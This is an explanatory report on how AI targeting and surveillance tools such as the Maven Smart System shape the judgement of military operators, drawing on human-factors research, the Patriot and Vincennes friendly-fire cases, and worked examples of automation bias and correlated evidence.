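# How military decision-support and surveillance AI affects human operators' judgement

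## What are these tools, and where does a human still decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data and to advise the people who plan and order attacks. The software finds vehicles in drone video, merges reports from many sources on one map, ranks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. A person still makes the formal decision. How much the software influences that decision is partly a psychological question, and it has become a practical one since the United States, Israel and Ukraine began using these tools in war.

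A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, which they may accept or reject. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), opens with a broad list of possible uses, including choosing whom or what to attack, deciding whom to detain and for how long, and predicting an adversary's next move. Militaries have had simpler systems for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer tools derive their rules from data. To identify a missile, the ICRC explains, such a tool measures how closely an object resembles the things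 labelled "missile" in its training data. The answer is therefore probabilistic, and the user often cannot see what the match is based on.

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the work of collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area. Tasking means deciding which sensor, aircraft or unit looks at or acts on what, and when. "Operator" is used broadly here to mean anyone who uses a tool's output in military work: an imagery analyst, a drone's sensor crew, a targeting officer, a legal adviser, a staff planner or the commander.

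In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) distinguish decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a swarm of drones. They count a system as decision support only if a human uses its output to make a decision. This excludes autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. They sort decision-support tasks into awareness, planning and prediction, and find that vendors' products often cover all three.

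### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes its history. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense directed that the system become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

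The number of Maven users is uncertain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps has a firmer figure for its own use, about 5,500 Marines in the month before a training summit in August 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence dating from October now covers every command in the service, and that Marines also file their situation reports through a Maven application. Maven therefore handles some of the routine reporting that commanders use to understand events, as well as targeting work.

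Maven takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, electronic communications, written intelligence reports and much else. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. All users see this data on the same live map. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalls that people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are his recollection rather than the result of a time study, but they explain why the shared map appeals to its users.

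Israel has reportedly used Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and reports from the field on a shared digital map.

### One target, from tasking to damage assessment

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes deliberate targeting, where there is time to include a target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target is identified too late to be included.

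Suppose a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves its garrison and drives into hill country. The commander has already made one important decision, to rank mobile launchers high among the campaign's objectives. A collection manager, the officer who allocates sensors, now chooses which drone searches which valley, and therefore what that drone stops watching. CSIS lists tasking among the functions of Maven's interface, so the manager may be choosing from a picture based partly on earlier machine detections.

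Maven's computer-vision models search drone video and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more footage than the available analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. With Maven, analysts concentrate on what the software has flagged. This greatly increases coverage, but they may not notice a launcher that the software misses.

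The software then sets the detection beside other relevant evidence, such as a radio intercept from the same valley or an old report of a missile depot. The analyst has to judge whether these are traces of one launcher or of several unrelated things. If the identification seems sound, staff open a file on the launcher and nominate it for a prioritised list, which goes to the commander. Software can now do much of the drafting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using Maven to generate target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and to rank the entries by strategic importance.

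Legal and civilian-harm checks come next. Staff must establish that the launcher is a lawful target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. They consult the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools, and estimate the harm an attack would do to nearby civilians. Software can model a weapon's effects and supply the estimate, but the ICRC holds that only people may judge whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. It adds that anyone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a military objective is unlikely to have met the legal duty to assess all available information. A legal adviser who reads the same map and file as the analyst will also rely on any outdated entry in them.

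For the strike, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or missile units within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven can also suggest a direction of attack and a munition. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike, and the order can go out from the same screen. Afterwards, the sensors capture new images, and analysts use them to judge whether the launcher is out of action. Klare reports that the system can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes.

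A person therefore has a decision to make at every step, ending with approval. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) similarly argue in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* that critical decisions are made at the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command, and influence one another. Holland Michel is concerned that when one system merges the steps, a single person replaces several who each contributed a judgement. That person can only accept or reject a finished proposal, which in effect means deciding whether to trust the system. CSIS is more favourable, saying that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or quality of judgement, but it doesn't measure either. They could both be right, since a staff could use the time it saves on gathering data to examine each target more closely, but whether staffs do so would need to be tested.

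### The language model inside Maven

Large language models, which are trained on text, came to Maven after Palantir and the AI company Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. An analyst can ask such a model questions in ordinary language and have it work through uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. An unnamed official at the same agency, whose word is the only basis for both figures, said that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold.

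The model that does this work has changed, though the record is unclear. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a court that Maven also runs Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, for purposes that include targeting and intelligence. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to Stanley, Maven's users on the top-secret network use nearly two billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), or up to six million pages. Stanley did not explain what operators asked Grok to do.

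These disclosures call for some caution. The government filed Stanley's statement to protect the power supply of xAI's data centres from a pollution lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. Stanley also credited Grok with efficiency gains in the first four days of the war on Iran, whereas CSIS names Anthropic as the company whose models had powered Maven's language tools until then. xAI also has an interest in the case. In its October brief, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes, xAI states that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations". It is reasonable to conclude that language models take part in targeting work on a large scale, but how much they influence an officer's choice of target is still unknown.

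### Twenty people and two thousand

The most often repeated claim about Maven is that, in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The study was meant to explain how the Army and its suppliers built Maven, not to measure its performance. Probasco gives the comparison without a target count, error rate or timing for either cell. CSIS later quoted the passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity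 but added no data.

The two cells also worked under very different conditions. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while Scarlet Dragon builds up from simulations to live fire against practice targets. Engineers from the supplying companies sat beside the Scarlet Dragon soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. At least 21 firms took part in the development, and the figure of 20 presumably excludes their staff. The claim makes it credible that software can remove most of the work of moving data between systems and passing requests up and down the chain, but it doesn't show whether 20 people judge targets as well as 2,000 did.

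Army leaders hope to increase the pace to a thousand decisions an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Describing the operator's side

A framework from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, helps to locate the effects of such tools. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the launcher example, pointing the drone's camera is acquisition, producing the yellow box and the merged map is analysis, and ranking the strike aircraft is decision selection. Releasing the weapon is action, which in Maven still requires a human order.

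An example from the ICRC shows how easily a product can move from analysis to decision selection. One system identifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another identifies it, with 85 per cent confidence, as an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The officer formally decides in both cases, but the second system supplies much of the reasoning.

Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situational awareness divides what an operator needs to have in mind into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An officer may perceive a truck on the map without understanding that it is a decoy, or without foreseeing that a bus will reach the crossroads before the missile does.

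Operators can rely on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong machine advice, such as confirming a fuel tanker that the tool has labelled a missile launcher. It also leads to omission errors, in which someone fails to notice or act on something, such as a real launcher, because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. Calibrated reliance means trusting a tool as much as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. How much trust is justified depends in part on the base rate, the share of examined cases that really are what the tool is meant to detect. Where launchers are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

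Probasco's interviews suggest that reliance changes with experience. Some soldiers at first dismissed AI for artillery, which may have been aversion or a fair verdict on the early algorithms. Later, operators who knew the system switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and in one case had the developers improve a model whose performance had dropped as the weather changed. This is close to calibrated reliance, but it depended on operators noticing the decline, which Probasco and colleagues caution they cannot always do. Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a tool has taken over its practice, would make the decline even harder to notice, because an analyst who seldom reads raw imagery is less able to judge whether the yellow box is right.

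## How can advice from a machine change an operator's reasoning?

When an analyst confirms a box that software has drawn around a vehicle, the analyst may have studied the vehicle, glanced at it or simply trusted the software, and the record of the decision looks the same in all three cases. Psychologists have described several ways a machine's advice can change an operator's reasoning, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied over-reliance and poor monitoring for decades. Claims that software weakens a targeting staff's skills or sense of responsibility depend more on argument and a few accidents.

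### From a label to a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one receives. Suppose the software labels a blurred shape in drone video "missile launcher, 85 per cent". The analyst then asks whether the shape is a launcher, rather than what it is, and looks for launcher features such as a long bed and heavy wheels, which a fuel tanker also has. Someone starting afresh might have noticed a petrol station at the edge of the frame and thought of a tanker, but an analyst who already has an answer may give that clue too little weight. Anchoring is well established in general psychology, though how strongly it affects trained imagery analysts is less certain.

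The machine's search can also replace the operator's own. An analyst looking for a launcher without help has to decide where to look, compare candidates and rule some out. An analyst given a list of detections can just work through the list. The analyst then overlooks any launcher the machine missed, and is more inclined to mistake a tanker for a launcher if the machine has listed it as one.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that such tools are partly meant to take over mental work. The US Navy's manual for the F/A-18 fighter tells pilots to stay off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. This is calibrated reliance, but catapult launches vary little and the Navy has carried out a great many of them. Software that searches unfamiliar hills for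 a camouflaged launcher has no comparable record.

Reduced monitoring develops more slowly. The screen shows one correct result after another, so each check takes effort and finds nothing. The operator checks less often, or less carefully, and is not really looking when an error appears. Laboratory researchers have reported this effect, which they call complacency, since the early 1990s. Soldiers know it too. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a general asking how to keep air-defence crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

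Despite these risks, most studies find that clinicians perform better overall when they use decision support, according to *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of research from several fields with a focus on healthcare. The review also notes that people often fail to recognise the new errors that decision support can introduce. A tool that prevents many mistakes can still lead a doctor or a targeting officer to make a few that they would not have made alone.

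### Why higher accuracy can weaken the human check

Operators learn from a tool's record, so they have better reason to trust a more accurate tool. But they also get less practice spotting its errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot if the developers have already removed the obvious ones.

Making a tool more accurate may not improve the final decisions if analysts come to trust it too much. In a hypothetical example, a tool mislabels 10 of every 100 vehicles and an alert analyst catches eight of those errors, so two get through. Developers then reduce the tool's errors to two in 100, but the analyst now trusts it so much that they catch neither, and two errors still get through. If the analyst caught one of them, the decisions would improve, so accuracy is still worth having. The danger is that a commander assumes the human check is as strong as it was with the older tool.

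Operators are often right to rely more on a more accurate tool. This reliance becomes automation bias when they carry their trust from one setting into another where the tool performs worse. For example, operators who saw a model do well in open desert may trust it just as much when they use the same software to search a crowded city, where it is less accurate.

### When the software starts to recommend

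An operator who receives a finished picture of events from a tool may not know which parts are doubtful, as someone who had built it up piece by piece would. If the tool fails, the operator has to reconstruct the picture in a hurry. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies, some of them military, in which situational awareness predicted performance. That finding does not show whether automation reduces situational awareness.

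In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it also took over a later stage in the sequence from acquiring information to acting on it. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating those that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each measure. A value of +1 means that the measure rose consistently with the degree of automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

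| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while the machine worked but hurt when people had to take over manually. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that automation reduces situational awareness is weaker than the average suggests, since awareness fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

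The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team suggests that people who choose an action themselves have to think the situation through, and so are better prepared if the machine stops. In the hunt for the missile launcher, an officer with a merged map still has to work out which aircraft can reach the valley and what lies in the way, but an officer with a ranked list of aircraft can approve the top entry without doing that work.

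This finding needs some care because the individual results suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The analysis also used ranks, which measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. In addition, the automation failed completely, so participants had to resume the task themselves, whereas a targeting tool is more likely to keep running and give a wrong answer that looks like its right ones.

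A flight experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) came closer to military practice. A computer located and identified the target, while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. This fits the idea that people stay engaged when they still have a decision to make, but a faster response doesn't show that the pilot would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

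The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from the nuclear industry. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Situational awareness rose with automation, and performance in failure conditions did not suffer as expected. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex ones.

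Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2014 analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the failure in the simulator was a valve in the plant, while the software guiding the crews kept working, so one would expect it to help them manage the fault. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.

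The reply is persuasive about the experiment's design, but it doesn't show that the 2014 result holds in professional settings, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question. For a targeting staff, the critical case is an experienced officer who receives a wrong recommendation with no sign of a problem. The nuclear simulator experiment did not test that case, and most of the 18 earlier experiments used novices.

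### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. It is therefore closer to an autonomous weapon than Maven is, but its crews must similarly decide whether to believe the software's classification of an object. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

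The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The missile crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply, and fired. The software had misclassified the jet because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

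This is strong evidence of deference to a machine, but the inquiry also lists causes that had little to do with the battery crew's psychology. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. Even a more sceptical crew would have had very little information to check the label against.

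Much of the trust in Patriot came from the Army itself. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem. Developers did not fully fix it, and the information did not reach training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of unquestioning trust. Units drilled set routines and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

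According to Hawley, commanders reacted to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. This did not prevent the second shootdown, of a Navy F/A-18 in April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. While searching for the reported missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18.

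The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Deference played some part, since the staff had accepted the false track as real, but the fatal mistake was not realising what mode the batteries were in. The extra human check failed because it depended on everyone remembering that setting.

The Patriot record also shows how a general impression of accuracy can mislead. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged every missile that threatened the areas it defended, and succeeded in at least eight of the nine cases. It shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but those aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. The base rate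 of enemy missiles was low, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one, so even very rare misclassifications made up a substantial share of the targets.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with nearly 300 people on board, after the crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can direct missiles at them. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Aegis worked correctly and showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

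The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The Navy's 1988 inquiry found that the ship's data were sound, and pointed to stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. Anchoring can explain this tendency as well as it explains deference to software, though here the first answer came from people.

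Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to contrast an Army that favoured the machine's judgement with a Navy that favoured the sailor's. They quote a warning in a Navy training manual that identification equipment may malfunction, but the manual dates from 1991, after the incident, so it can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned. The crew also seems not to have taken in the correct altitude, rather than to have considered and rejected it. The case is therefore weak evidence for algorithm aversion, although In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people often undermine accurate decision aids through such aversion. The Vincennes is better evidence that accurate data on a screen may not correct a belief the crew already holds.

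### Responsibility and skill

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, uses the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface can put between a person and the consequences of a decision. The officer sees a finished recommendation with a score and a button to approve it. Approval feels like routine paperwork, and the officer attributes part of the choice to the machine. As a result, the officer may check less and approve a strike that they would have hesitated to propose. The same can happen between colleagues, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. An analyst may pass on a doubtful identification because a lawyer will review it, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has settled the question.

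This account is plausible, but the military evidence for it is thin. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues says that Patriot operators in effect ceded control to the machine, but this doesn't show whether they felt less responsible. The operators who fired on the Tornado believed that a missile was heading for them, which is enough to explain their decision. Operators could also still be held formally responsible. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the director had acted in line with Army training and with widespread beliefs about the system's reliability.

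The evidence for deskilling is stronger in aviation. In 2009 ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Accident analysts asked whether the pilots lacked practice because automation had made such emergencies so rare. The accident alone can't show this, because a confusing burst of cockpit warnings may also have contributed to the crew's errors. Imagery analysts who seldom read raw images could lose skill in the same way, but this is still a prediction.

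The Army reported that Patriot officers had lost skills. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed for situational awareness "have atrophied". The immediate cause was a choice about training, though automation may have made that choice look safe. Hawley adds that the Army reduced both training and the experience level of its crews after 1991. An armed force can thus lose skills because it decides it no longer needs them, as well as because individuals fall out of practice.

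### How one error spreads through a staff

Having several people review a target is a safeguard only if they can make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same wrong entry on a shared map, they may all miss the error one time in ten. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). All three crews were using the same type of system, so their agreement was much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

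Procedures can also make repeated evidence look independent. The Patriot software used the lack of a transponder reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile. When the Tornado did not answer the transponder query, the silence seemed to support the missile label, but the crew's check added little because the software had already counted the missing reply. A targeting staff could make the same mistake by treating an analyst's confirmation, a confidence score and a priority ranking as separate evidence when all three derive from one detection.

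Shared displays can also prevent errors. According to the National Academies, teams tend to perform better when their members share an understanding of the facts they all need, and the isolated Patriot battery in Kuwait suffered from having no shared picture. Preventing errors depends on colleagues being able to add information that the display lacks, and on someone acting on it.

Operators can draw a conclusion that the machine did not give them. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and fired at another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship's screens showed the aircraft as "unknown", and the team in the combat information centre believed they were anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).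 The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ship's combat system, so the equipment was partly at fault. But the team, not the software, judged the jets to be missiles, despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly, as The Washington Times (2025) reports.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. The U.S. Navy cites poor cohesion and too little joint training across the carrier strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, its phrase for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is going wrong. A junior officer who doubts an entry on Maven's shared map would be in a similar position, needing evidence from outside the map and a commander willing to hear it before the order goes out.

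## What do surveillance and sensor-tasking tools do to an operator's picture of events?

An operator who doubts the shared map needs evidence from another source, but software increasingly influences what evidence is available. It finds objects in imagery, follows them, summarises their habits and helps to choose where the next drone goes. Every kind of output contains judgements that a person would otherwise have had to make, even though none of it is a recommendation. An operator may nevertheless treat the output as simply what the camera saw.

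A detection box appears when the model's score for a patch of the image passes a threshold set by developers or users. A patch that scores just below the threshold gets no box, the same as a patch that scores zero. The software also joins detections over time into a line, called a track, and treats them as one vehicle. If the truck with the missile drives under trees and two trucks come out, the software has to attach the line to one of them. An analyst who sees the unbroken line an hour later may not know that there was any doubt about which truck it should follow.

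A pattern-of-life summary condenses days or weeks of movement into a routine, such as a truck's night visits to a depot. If a drone watched the truck on four nights out of 14 and saw it at the depot on three, the summary could report this as three nights in four or three in 14. The first sounds much more like a routine. Operators can also make omission errors, in which they miss an event because the system gave no alert.

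In Endsley's terms, a box affects what the operator perceives, while a track and a pattern of life also supply part of the understanding and a forecast. A tool can therefore contribute to all three levels of situational awareness without recommending anything. Its labels can also go out of date. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has drawn attention to this danger because the building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

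### What people miss beside a marked object

Even a correct marker can have a drawback. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, seated 16 people, half of them military, in a small room whose walls displayed hilly terrain. The participants had to find a tank, a soldier or a land mine and report its direction. On a simulated helmet display, an arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and a lock-on symbol appeared once the object came into view. Soldiers never had a marker. In one trial in ten, the scene also included an unmarked nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers made the device stand out more from the background than the other objects and told participants that reporting it took priority.

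People found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, and they eventually found nearly all of both. They also reported almost every tank and soldier, but they reported the nuclear device in only 72 per cent of trials when it was near an unmarked soldier and 53 per cent when it was near a marked tank. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, in which a marker draws attention to one object at the expense of others nearby.

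The 19-point difference may overstate the marker's effect. The marked objects were tanks and the unmarked ones were soldiers, and a tank might have drawn the eye even without a marker. Each trial also ended once the participant had reported something, so participants who missed the device had reported the tank first and might have seen the device later. An analyst who has time to keep looking after confirming a box could do better.

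The arrow was also never wrong, so the experiment could not show how people treat markers that sometimes mislead. In later doctoral work, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that the tunnelling depended on how reliable the markers were.

The marker's position also affects what operators notice and how well they identify it. Yeh and colleagues compared a symbol drawn over the object itself, much like Maven's yellow box, with one at a fixed place on the display. Participants who saw the symbol over the object noticed the nuclear device somewhat more often, though the difference was statistically reliable only in the trials with soldiers. But they were less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, and the military participants took 0.6 seconds longer to do it. The researchers could not explain the delay, though they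 had noted beforehand that a symbol over an object might hide the details needed to identify it.

Later studies differ on how general the tunnelling effect is. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, found that task-relevant markers drew attention and impaired the search for unmarked targets, including in virtual reality. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports a different result from a US Army study of 40 active-duty soldiers. The soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint as a figure in camouflage walked towards them through a crowd of civilians. They had to decide from the uniform's pattern whether to shoot the figure or let it pass, and also report any civilian who appeared at a nearby window. A yellow box surrounded the figure in one round, a soft glow surrounded it in another, and a third round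 had no marker.

The markers made little difference to how quickly soldiers noticed the figure, how often they identified it correctly or whether they saw the civilian at the window. With the box, soldiers let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres instead of nearly 28. They mistook friendly figures for enemies about twice as often as the reverse (error rates of 31 and 15 per cent), and the markers did not significantly change this bias.

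The two experiments are compatible because their markers differed. Yeh's arrow led people to a hidden object and was always right. The Army's box surrounded a figure walking towards the soldier in plain view, and similar boxes appeared around roughly a third of the civilians. A soldier had little reason to trust the box and did not need it to find the figure. A detector that searches hours of video for a rare launcher is more like Yeh's arrow. The Army researchers also cite radiology studies in which software that marks suspicious spots led doctors to stop searching too early, especially when the disease was rare.

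Neither experiment tested imagery analysts, who watch real video for hours and are trained in what to look for. Such studies may be scarce because developers tend to measure technical performance instead. *State-of-the-art in human-centric studies*, a review by Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi of up to 40 studies of AI tools for situational awareness in security work, notes that evaluators frequently use technical measures such as a model's accuracy, which leave out the model's effect on its user.

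### When a flag attracts more sensors

A detection can also influence where the next sensor looks. This is often sensible. *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece, 2013), which drew on interviews with 14 American soldiers who had worked with surveillance on deployment, concluded that sensors very rarely find anything useful unless staff already have some information about what to look for. A model's flag is one such lead. This becomes a problem when staff treat what the sensors find as independent support for the flag that prompted the search.

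In a hypothetical area of 1,000 valleys, 50 hide a missile launcher. A model examines satellite images and flags 80 per cent of the valleys with a launcher and 10 per cent of those without. It makes 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so a flagged valley has about a 30 per cent chance of hiding a launcher. The collection manager sends a drone to one of the flagged valleys, and the same model examines the video and flags the valley again.

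If the second flag were independent of the first, the chance of a launcher would rise to 77 per cent. But the model may have flagged a fuel tanker that looks like a launcher. The tanker is still there when the drone arrives, so the model flags it again. If the model always gives the same result both times, whether the object is a launcher or a tanker, the second flag adds no information.

| Flags on the same valley | Chance of a launcher if flags are independent | Chance if the model repeats its first answer |
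|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 77% | 30% |
| Three | 96% | 30% |

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. A drone's closer view adds some information, and an analyst who sees the video without the label may recognise the tanker. But staff who see three entries from two kinds of sensor on the map could easily put the probability at 96 per cent when it is much nearer to 30.

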